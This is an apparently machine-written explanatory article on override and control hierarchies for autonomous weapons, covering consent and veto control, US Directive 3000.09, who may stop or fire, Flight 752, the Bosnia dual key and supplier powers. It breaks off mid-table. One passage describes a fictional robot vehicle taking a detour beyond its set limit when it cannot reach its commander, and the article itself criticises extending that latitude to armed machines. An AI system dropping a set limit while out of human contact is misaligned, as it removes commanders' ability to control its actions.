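# Human Override and Control Hierarchies in Autonomous Weapons

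## What an override is and how weapons are supervised

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without further human input. Armed forces control such weapons through overrides, which are commands that replace or cancel what a weapon, or someone commanding it, would otherwise do. For example, an operator can call off a drone's dive, and a headquarters can countermand the operator. Several people and programs may be able to command the same weapon, so there must be rules, set in advance, for who may give which commands and which command takes precedence when two conflict. These rules are the weapon's override hierarchy.

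A control hierarchy includes several kinds of command. A permission is a valid human authorisation that the weapon must have before it may attack. A stop halts or aborts an attack and can never start one. A takeover transfers control of the weapon from one operator, station or program to another. A redirection sends the weapon from one target to another by combining a stop for the old target with a permission for the new one.

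Weapons that finish an attack by themselves are much older than modern AI. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, begins his short history of them with a 1943 torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. By the 1980s, the US Army's Patriot batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships had automatic modes for air raids too large for a human crew to handle, and their crews could quickly take back control.

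### One attack, from launch to impact

Three people supervise an imaginary loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it with a warhead. The operator sits a few kilometres away with a video feed and a radio link. The company commander ordered the mission and holds engagement authority, the right to order an attack on a target. A safety officer tracks friendly troops and civilians on a separate network, and may stop an attack but not order one. A team this small is realistic. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage.

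Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "detect-to-engage sequence" or the "kill chain". For this munition they run as follows.

| Stage | What the munition does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Loads a search area, a time limit and a type of target | Refuse to launch, or change any of the limits |
| Search | Flies to the area, circles and scans | Recall it, move the search area, or fly it by hand |
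| Detection and tracking | Picks out a vehicle and follows it | Steer for a better look, or tell it to ignore the vehicle |
| Identification | Matches the vehicle against the target type | Reject or correct the match |
| Selection | Marks the vehicle as the thing to attack | Permit the attack, stop it, or choose another target |
| Dive | Steers itself at the vehicle | Stop it, or redirect it to something close by |
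| Final moments | Has no room left to pull away | Nothing |

The last two rows matter most to anyone designing an override, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the dive begins 500 metres from the target at 50 metres a second, so it lasts ten seconds. If the airframe needs the last 100 metres to pull away, a stop must arrive within the first eight seconds. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a family car beside the truck and press the button, and the radio takes one more, the car must come into view in the first four seconds for the stop to arrive in time.

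With other weapons, operators lose the ability to intervene much earlier. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, piloted it for most of its flight and had to give up control only at the final dive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule after launch. CNAS describes a US bomb that scatters 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead finds its own vehicle within seconds, and Work points out that having a human check every warhead would take 40 operators.

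Designers can build a later stopping point into a weapon, but doing so has drawbacks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US developed a loitering weapon called LOCAAS, which could fly out 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area if it flew a shorter distance first. Defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets. A data link could have let a human approve each attack first, but by Work's account the link would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

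### Consent, veto and the loop

At the selection stage, the commander can choose between two arrangements. Under control by consent, the weapon attacks only after a human approves. Under control by veto, it attacks unless a human rejects the attack in time. The operator may have the same screen and buttons in both, but the weapon acts differently when nobody answers. If jamming cuts the radio just as the munition has marked a truck, it keeps circling under consent but dives at the truck under veto.

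Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on "the loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without human input or interaction. Having a human in the loop is therefore roughly control by consent, and having one on the loop is roughly control by veto.

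The terms are harder to apply to actual machines. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that a person's place depends on how much of the task the loop includes, using the example of a car's adaptive cruise control. If the loop includes all of driving, the driver who sets the cruise control and steers is in the loop. If it includes only speed and following distance, the same driver is on it. Similarly, if the loop for the imaginary munition includes only the dive, an operator who can abort is on the loop, but if it includes the whole mission, the commander who ordered the launch is in it. DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general who would count a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

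Reference works disagree too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes some "fire and forget" missiles as "in the loop" because a human identified the target, although the crew may have no way to call the missile back. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes a rifle that times its own shots at a human-selected target as "on the loop", and an automatic sentry gun as "out of the loop" even though its commander can switch it off. Someone designing overrides therefore can't tell from these labels whether a human can stop a weapon once it is in operation, which is a serious defect in the vocabulary.

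DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement and obscure the role of people who shaped the decision earlier. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, objects that the terms conflate control of an operation with control of an individual weapon. Some human always authorises the use of force in an operation, but that does not mean anyone is watching a given missile. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard, but Horowitz, who favours wider use of autonomy, says that phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

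Consent and veto avoid some of this confusion because they describe one decision at a time, by what the weapon does if nobody answers. The same weapon can also change from one to the other. Sailors normally have direct control of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, but Horowitz describes how they switch it to an automatic mode when too many threats come in at once. Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target. One therefore cannot tell how people supervise a weapon only from what its hardware can do.

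### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The most widely cited definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US policy on such weapons, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. The 2023 text has three categories:

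- An autonomous weapon, after someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails.
- A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

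A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. If the commander sends the imaginary munition against the four trucks now parked at a certain bridge, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the order is to attack any truck of that model inside the search area, the munition is autonomous, and it is also operator-supervised if the operator can break off each attack in time. If the operator must choose every truck before the munition dives, it is semi-autonomous again.

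The boundary is unclear when targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks. If it may, software is making choices that the commander supposedly made at launch.

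The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) complains that the text doesn't specify what level is appropriate or who determines it. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz says the drafters left those words out on purpose. Officials keep saying that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a US colonel who said in 2021 that policy demanded a human in the decision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a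 defence official who said in 2026 that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets appropriate judgment as requiring that commanders and operators remain able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it. The definitions weaken this interpretation, because a separate category for weapons that accept an override would have little point if every autonomous weapon had to accept one. Stronger support comes from elsewhere in the Department of Defense directive, which applies the department's ethical principles to weapons that use AI. One of those principles calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but it does not specify who should have that ability or whether it must last until the final seconds of an attack. The directive also requires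 a weapon to break off or seek operator input when it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, but the weapon's own program applies that limit without a human command. The directive therefore leaves most of the override hierarchy to the people who design and field each weapon.

### Who can command the weapon

The imaginary munition has three humans around it, but commands that affect it can come from more places than that. Working outwards from the machine, the layers are:

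- the onboard controller, the program that flies the munition, tracks vehicles and, in some modes, selects targets;
- the safety monitor, a simple, separately checked program that takes control when a more complex one is about to break a limit, for instance by turning the munition back at the edge of its search area;
- the operator;
- the commander;
- higher headquarters, which may call off an attack that the commander wants or tighten the rules for a whole region;
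- the government, which may forbid a kind of target or agree to a ceasefire;
- outsiders, such as an ally with troops nearby or a company that supplies the software.

A command channel is a path by which commands reach the weapon, such as the operator's radio link or the onboard safety monitor. A government seldom has its own channel to a single drone and acts through the people below it. The safety officer, who can stop attacks, is neither above nor below the commander, who can order them.

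Suppliers usually exert their influence long before a launch. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and how President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. A contract term barring such use restricts what an armed force may build or activate, but it doesn't let the company stop a munition in flight. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use models like Anthropic's inside autonomous weapons.

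Software may also take a place higher up the list. Some programs already merge sensor feeds and assign tasks to many drones at once. CSIS argues that such a program can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover it. If that is right, the imaginary operator might one day receive a target from one machine and pass it to another.

### A right to stop and a right to fire

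Many of these layers could reasonably have the right to stop the munition, but far fewer should have the right to make it fire, because a mistaken attack is harder to correct than a mistaken stop. If the safety officer stops an attack on what turns out to be an enemy truck, the truck drives on, but the munition can perhaps circle round for another try. If the commander orders an attack on what turns out to be an ambulance, no later command can undo it.

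Stopping an attack can still do harm. A mistaken stop to a ship's Phalanx gun may let a missile through to the crew, and a munition that breaks off its dive still has to come down somewhere with a live warhead. Control by veto also makes the right to stop an attack harder to separate from the right to fire. Suppose the safety officer stops an attack, and someone else cancels the stop while the munition is still tracking the truck. Under control by consent, the munition waits for new approval, but under control by veto it may resume the attack, so whoever can cancel a stop has, in effect, a right to fire.

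## Deciding who in the chain of command may permit, stop or take over

Designers can assign the rights in an override hierarchy by drawing up a table with the rights down the side and their possible holders across the top. Besides permitting, stopping, redirecting and taking over, the table needs a row for clearing a stop, because some stops are latched, which means they stay in force until someone with the right to clear them does so. Here is one workable allocation for the imaginary loitering munition under control by consent.

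| Right | Operator | Unit commander | Higher headquarters | Political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit an attack | Only on targets the commander has delegated | Yes, within the mission's area and time limit | Yes, and may reserve sensitive targets for itself | Set limits on targets, but do not approve single attacks |
| Stop an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through headquarters |
| Redirect | Only to a target that already has permission | Yes, within the search area | Yes, including to another unit's area | No |
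| Take over | Yes, from the onboard controller | May hand the munition to another operator | May hand it to another unit | No |
| Clear a stop | Own stops only | Own stops and the operator's | Any stop except a political one | Own stops only |

The safety officer's only rights are to stop any attack and to lift those stops. The unit commander can't lift the safety officer's stop, because the commander wants the attack. Disputes between them go to headquarters. Allies may also hold a right to stop attacks. Each right should belong to a post with a named deputy, because a commander may be asleep, reassigned or killed.

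### Low or high in the chain

The best argument for placing permission low in the chain of command is that the operator may have a better view of the target than headquarters and little time to consult it. For example, a truck may be in view for only a minute. The operator can see soldiers loading rockets onto it, while headquarters sees a symbol on a map and has 30 other units to follow. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, adds that reserving the authority to release the weapon for the defence secretary or a regional commander would limit the use of a weapon meant for ordinary tactical fighting.

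But the operator may not know that the truck belongs to an allied special forces team, or that a truce starts in an hour. Senior people also answer for the result. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), points out that the law of command responsibility applies at every level from the front line to civilian leaders. Commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known of their forces' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

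Deveraux would assign release authority according to the weapon. Divisions or joint task forces would authorize weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions would authorize less controversial ones. The surroundings probably matter as much as the distance, since a short-range munition over a town can do more harm than a long-range one over a desert.

The right to stop an attack is easier to assign, because several people can hold it at once. The operator needs it because a weapon's dive lasts seconds, too short a time to ask anyone else. Headquarters needs it because it may be the only one that knows a friendly patrol has entered the area.

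Redirection is more contentious. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* discusses the drones that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. In one hypothetical case, F-35 pilots and their drones are hunting enemy aircraft when a command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post can send the drones to protect it, leaving the pilots to carry on at greater risk. The pilots couldn't make that choice themselves because they don't know of the threat. But a command post that can remove a pilot's drones mid-fight can also get the pilot killed. CSIS would have pilots direct the drones on missions that need quick adjustment, and command centres direct them where concentrating force matters more.

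Anyone who takes over a weapon has to understand the situation around it, which is a good reason to leave control with the operator who has been watching the scene. Headquarters still needs some right to take over, because an operator may be dead, captured or disobeying orders. With modern networks, leaders may be tempted to intervene in other cases too. Simonetti and Tripodi warn in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* that political leaders can now control even small tactical actions in real time, which could over-centralise command. If headquarters objects to what a unit is doing, it can usually order a stop and then hand the weapon to another trained crew.

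The operator who broke off a dive because of a family car can see when the car has gone, so requiring a senior officer to clear the stop would waste an attack that nobody still objects to. Reserving that decision for a senior officer, though, prevents the person who wants the attack from overriding someone else's objection. Under control by veto, clearing a stop can restart the attack, so the person who clears it should also hold engagement authority for that target. The safety officer could then withdraw an objection, but the attack would not resume until the commander cleared the stop.

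### How armed forces delegate the right to fire

Air defence has the most developed system of delegation, because crews have little time and friendly aircraft share the sky with hostile ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, describes the American arrangement. The commander of a joint force appoints an area air defence commander, who holds the authority to identify aircraft, commit weapons against them and engage them. The area commander may delegate these authorities to regional or sector commanders, and should pass them to the "lowest practical level" that the rules of engagement allow. Delegated authority can be limited to certain weapons and areas. For example, an air base commander may receive authority to use the base's own weapons inside a defined zone around it.

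Commanders can also loosen or tighten many crews' permission at once by announcing a weapons control status:

- Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

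The choice between weapons free and weapons tight matters most for unidentified aircraft, which a crew may fire at under weapons free but not under weapons tight. An autonomous weapon could have the same three settings (free, tight and hold), and under weapons hold it would need a human's permission for each target. The self-defence exception is harder to carry over, because crews keep that right under every setting to protect their own lives, and a loitering munition has nobody aboard. Designers should probably leave the exception out unless the weapon protects people nearby. Even then, commanders would have to state it explicitly because, according to the U.S. Air Force advisory, American self-defence rules may or may not cover the defence of others.

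Other orders apply to a single engagement. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, a US Navy training manual, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing on a target, which includes destroying missiles already in flight. In traditional US doctrine, a "cease fire" order lets those missiles continue. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US standard for air-defence displays, has separate symbols for the two orders, which an operator or an automatic function can impose. A table of rights needs the same precision, because an operator with a stop button must know whether it stops a munition already in the air or only prevents the next launch.

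Navies often let silence count as approval. Under command by negation, the admiral of an American carrier group puts one subordinate in charge of air defence and another of hunting submarines. Each acts on their own initiative and keeps the admiral informed, and the admiral steps in only to forbid something. Officers announce their plans with the abbreviation UNODIR, "unless otherwise directed". The practice suits ships that are far apart, may be keeping radio silence and have perhaps a minute to deal with an incoming missile. It is in effect control by veto, applied to people. If the admiral's radio fails, a human subordinate can still notice that something looks wrong and hold back, whereas a weapon under veto will do so only if its program covers the case.

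A superior's veto is also a weak safeguard when the superior depends on the subordinate for information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* told its regional headquarters that it would fire on an approaching Iranian F-14 fighter unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed, asking only that the ship warn the aircraft again first. The aircraft was in fact an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people aboard died when the ship shot it down.

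### Flight 752 and the silent headquarters

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, Iranian air defences were on alert for retaliation. A Revolutionary Guard missile crew near Tehran fired two missiles at what looked to them like a hostile target. The missiles hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran's main airport, and killed all 176 people aboard.

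According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by 105 degrees and the departing airliner seemed to be approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures barred operators from firing if they could not reach the centre and had no order to fire, but the operator fired anyway. The head of the Guard's aerospace force said at the time that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

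The rules called for control by consent, with only headquarters able to give permission to fire, but the launcher accepted a command from the operator alone. A frightened or confused operator could therefore fire without permission. Designers can prevent this by making the launcher require a code from headquarters, as some nuclear weapons do. But if the target had been a cruise missile, such a lock would have kept the operator from stopping it. Someone has to choose between those risks in advance and write down the choice.

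American doctrine has an example, although it concerns attacks on enemy air forces, not the defence of a city. *JP 3-01*, the 2017 US manual on countering air and missile threats, normally requires a force to coordinate such attacks with other affected commanders. The force may attack without coordinating in exceptional circumstances if the joint force commander approves. The commander of the attacking force is then responsible for the increased risk of friendly fire.

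In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people, with the longest term going to the launcher's commander, and relatives of the dead dismissed the trial as a sham. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shooting, but it blamed senior officials as well as the crew, because they had left the airspace open to airliners while their missile crews expected an attack. Those officials knew more about the overall situation, and closing the airspace was an override that only they could order. The Canadian criticism deserves weight because most of the evidence about the crew comes from the Iranian state, which had reason to blame junior people.

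### Many to stop, few to fire

Armed forces already give many people the right to stop an attack. The *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a list of standard American radio words, defines "abort" as a directive to cease an attack. When aircraft support ground troops, either the controller on the ground or the aircrew can call it, regardless of rank. The argument for this is that one person may notice something the others miss.

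Each additional person with the right to stop attacks can also stop a sound one by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in every 100 proposed attacks are mistakes, and that each person with this right would stop half of the mistaken attacks and 1 in 20 of the sound ones. If *n* people decide independently and each has a chance *p* of stopping a given attack, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is 0.5 for a mistaken attack and 0.05 for a sound one.

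| People who may stop | Mistaken attacks stopped, out of 5 | Sound attacks stopped, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 17.6 |

Going from one person to four prevents about two more mistaken attacks and blocks about 13 more sound ones. The change is worthwhile if the truck will still be there tomorrow, but a ship under missile attack might not survive having a sound shot blocked. Four people also rarely judge independently. If they all watch the same blurred video, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a safety officer with a separate source of information is more useful than a fourth viewer.

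Wrongful stops have lost battles and led to deaths. In May 1940 the German high command halted its tanks outside Dunkirk for about two days, which helped more than 300,000 Allied soldiers escape by sea. Under control by consent, refusing permission has the same effect as a stop. In September 2009 officers in an American command post refused repeated requests for artillery from troops under ambush at Ganjgal, in Afghanistan. Five Americans and several of their Afghan allies died. US military investigators concluded that failures in the command post had contributed directly to the deaths.

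The law nevertheless favours a wide right to stop. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A neighbouring clause binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one does not specify who must act. The Red Cross commentary of 1987 applies it primarily to the people carrying out the attack. An operator who sees that the target is a school bus must therefore break off the attack, even if only the commander could order it. A hierarchy that denied operators the right to stop would leave them unable to obey the law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross considers the duty, as far as compliance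 is feasible, part of customary law, which binds all states.

The article binds people who can still stop the attack. It does not outlaw every weapon that nobody can call back, and armies have always fired shells, which can't be recalled. Lawyers disagree about to whom the problem must become apparent when the weapon is autonomous. If the munition's camera records the bus but nobody is watching the video, perhaps no human has a duty to act. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, cites earlier work by both for the view that the law requires competent analysis, which need not be human. On that view, the weapon's own program would have to recognise the bus and break off the attack. If it can't do so reliably, the commander should keep a human watching or choose another weapon.

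### When the override is the mistake

Jensen and Sharp would judge people who intervene by whether the intervention was justifiable in the circumstances, regardless of the result. Suppose the safety officer stops a munition from diving at what looks like an ambulance, but the vehicle is a disguised rocket launcher that kills three soldiers an hour later. The officer saw ambulance markings, so he or she would not be to blame. If the munition's program rejects a target, the commander overrules it, and the munition hits a bus, the commander would be responsible unless there was good reason to think the program was wrong.

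The test has a precedent in the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway during a retreat in 1944. In 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this devastation. The destruction had not been necessary, but the judges accepted that it could have seemed so on the information he had at the time.

Jensen and Sharp expect people to distrust their own judgment when it differs from that of a machine with a good record. They want armed forces to encourage intervention, but also to have a way to penalise people who intervene wrongly. These aims may conflict, because if interventions lead to inquiries and failures to intervene don't, leaving the machine alone is safest for an officer's career. The remedy is to judge an operator who watched a doubtful attack and did nothing by the same test as one who intervened. Command responsibility already covers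 such omissions by commanders. Deveraux proposes formal investigations of unintended attacks and perhaps a mishap database like the one for aviation safety. The database could record both wrongful stops and missed stops.

Writers also disagree about weapons that nobody can stop. Jensen and Sharp argue that commanders who can't turn a weapon off can't be held responsible when it goes astray. Miller argues that commanders can be responsible without directly controlling each attack, as long as the design lets them understand what the weapon can do, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate anything unexpected. Miller has the better argument, because a commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can recall it has accepted the risk on behalf of everyone in the search area.

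### From human control to human command

All these rights assume that someone can use them while the weapon is operating. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that this will often be untrue. They note that most definitions of meaningful human control include an operator with the means and time to intervene. But jamming can cut the operator off, and waiting for a human loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive to armies. They would replace control with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command. A commander would tell subordinates, some of them machines, what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how.

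The term "advance control directive" comes from an earlier proposal with a different mechanism, Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which people record how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. An advance control directive would record, before an operation, what an autonomous weapon may do in a range of situations. Commanders would write it with experts and without time pressure, after studying the weapon in trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down weapons that act faster than people can think and speed up those that spend weeks at sea. The people who authorised the directive would answer for the weapon's actions. Devitt proposes only the method and leaves open what any particular directive should forbid.

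Such a directive is a permission given early, and may well be better than one a tired operator can give in three seconds. But the medical comparison is weak in places. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander decides about other people's lives. A doctor can see when a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, but there may be nobody to notice this when a weapon attacks. Even in medicine, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills had failed, partly because people can't predict what they will want in situations they have never faced.

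Hepworth and colleagues would leave more decisions to the machine. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its orders are to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall aim is to save the soldier. The commander approves once contact returns.

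This seems sensible for an ambulance, but an armed vehicle with the same freedom would drop one of its limits just when nobody could stop it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive takes the opposite approach, requiring such a weapon to break off the engagement or seek operator input.

Mission command also relies on mutual trust, a principle that Hepworth and colleagues accept does not apply to machines. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which might leave no individual to answer for a death. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists on effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Armed forces can combine mission command with human supervision. An advance directive can set the targets, the area and an expiry time, while the people in the table keep their rights to stop the weapon for as long as the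 link works.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is planning a new headquarters that might change who holds some of these rights. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for all the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", with a target date of 1 October 2027. U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, had announced its own version in April (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

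Regional commanders currently direct most operations in their areas, under the president and the defence secretary. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command's approved mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities. If the Autonomous Warfare Command only supplies and trains forces, regional commanders will keep engagement authority. The new command would then affect overrides indirectly, for example by choosing which drones to buy and how to train their operators.

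A Senate committee's earlier proposal had a similar emphasis. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* spoke of how to deliver systems to the combatant commanders. But the mission statement also promises "persistent combat power". If the new command runs drone operations itself, two four-star officers could have claims on the same drones over the same sea, and the Pentagon would have to decide which officer may redirect or recall the drones.

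That decision is still open, and so is the command's legal basis, because a new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's authorities and 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage is in doubt. Each service is also to set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). If those components take part in operations, the table of rights will need another column.

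## Deciding what allies, suppliers and exporting states may stop

Some override rights belong to parties outside the user's chain of command. An ally may have to approve a strike, a software company may forbid certain uses of its product, and a country that exports a weapon may be able to ground it by withholding parts or data. An armed force that leaves these rights out of its table may first learn of them during an operation.

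### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

In June 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council allowed member states to use air power to support UN peacekeepers in and around six "safe areas", towns that it had told the warring sides not to attack. NATO had the aircraft, but the UN's lightly armed troops on the ground would suffer any retaliation. That summer the two organisations settled on a "dual key", under which NATO could bomb only if a NATO commander and a UN official both approved. The quorum, meaning the number of key holders who must agree before a command is valid, was two out of two, so either organisation could block an attack by not answering.

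The UN was slow to answer requests. At first, its approval had to come from the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. In early 1994 he let Yasushi Akashi, his civilian representative in the region, approve close air support, meaning attacks on forces that were firing at peacekeepers. A battalion's request still had to pass through the UN's military headquarters to reach Akashi. When French peacekeepers near Bihać made the first such request that March, approval took so long that NATO's aircraft never attacked.

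The UN also had good reason to hesitate. In May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition stores near Pale, Bosnian Serb forces took several hundred peacekeepers hostage and chained some of them to likely targets. In July the same army attacked the safe area of Srebrenica, and the Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support several times. On 11 July NATO aircraft circled from early morning, waiting for approval, until they had to return to Italy for fuel. Two jets dropped bombs that afternoon, when the town was already falling. The Bosnian Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, and the Dutch defence minister asked for the air strikes to stop. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

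Earlier bombing might not have saved the town, but the dual key was still flawed because it gave a veto to the organisation whose people were within the enemy's reach. The enemy could influence the veto by taking hostages, and a faster procedure would not have changed that.

Governments dealt with both problems that summer. At a conference in London on 21 July, they agreed to answer an attack on Goražde, another safe area, with heavy bombing, and NATO soon extended the threat to the other safe areas. Boutros-Ghali passed the UN key to General Bernard Janvier, the UN military commander in the region, which took civilian officials out of the decision. The UN also pulled peacekeepers out of exposed positions. On 28 August, a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 43 people. Janvier was away, so the British general Rupert Smith turned the UN key, and NATO began a bombing campaign on 30 August.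 Both keys were still needed, but officers who could act within hours now held them, and their governments had already agreed what should trigger bombing.

The imaginary munition's dive lasts ten seconds, which is too short for an ally to turn a key during the attack, so the ally would have to approve a search area, a time limit and a type of target before launch. Even then, requiring a second key would leave more sound requests without approval. If each of two key holders independently approves 80 of every 100 sound requests in time, only 64 get both approvals.

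### The national red card

A red card gives a coalition member less power than a key does, because the member can withhold its own forces from a strike but cannot forbid the strike. States that join a coalition usually give its commander limited control over their forces and keep full command. In American-led air campaigns, a contributing country typically posts an officer to the operations centre to check proposed targets against that country's laws and rules of engagement. If the officer refuses a target, the coalition commander can drop it or assign it to another country's aircraft.

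The right applies on the ground too. In June 1999 Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo, which Russian troops had reached first. Mike Jackson, the British general commanding NATO's force there, refused, and the British government backed him. Clark formally outranked Jackson, but a national government could overrule Clark on the use of its own soldiers.

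A coalition can accept red cards more easily than dual keys, because an absent or overcautious officer deprives it of only one country's forces. Red cards give people near the target less protection, since another country may still bomb it. The officer may also know too little to object. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside wrecked the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had a red-card holder in the coalition's headquarters. A Dutch commission led by former minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded in 2025 that the country had depended too heavily on American information.

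Autonomous weapons make it harder to say which forces are a country's own. A Dutch sensor might find a truck, an American program might assign it as a target, and a Polish munition might attack it. Each country could reasonably claim a red card. The simplest answer is probably for each to attach conditions to whatever it contributes, including sensor data, and for the program that assigns targets to treat those conditions as limits. Countries would also have to agree whether a red card still applies after launch, because pulling a drone out of a fight may expose the troops it was protecting.

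### Three powers a supplier may have

Suppose a company supplies the program that recognises trucks for the imaginary munition, and wants a human to approve every attack. It could write that limit into the contract, but if the army broke the contract, the munition would still dive, and the company could only sue or refuse to sell the next version. It could instead train the program not to mark a target without an operator's approval. The limit would then take effect during the mission, without anyone at the company needing to know. Or the company could keep a technical means of switching the program off, such as a remote command or a licence that it must keep renewing. Only this last option would let people at the company intervene during a war.

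Politicians and officials often treat the three as the same. The clearest public account of how they differ in practice is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the dispute over Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. The ruling covers both the commercial version of Claude and Claude Gov, the version for national security work.

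| Power | What the buyer can do about it | What the ruling records about Claude |
|---|---|---|
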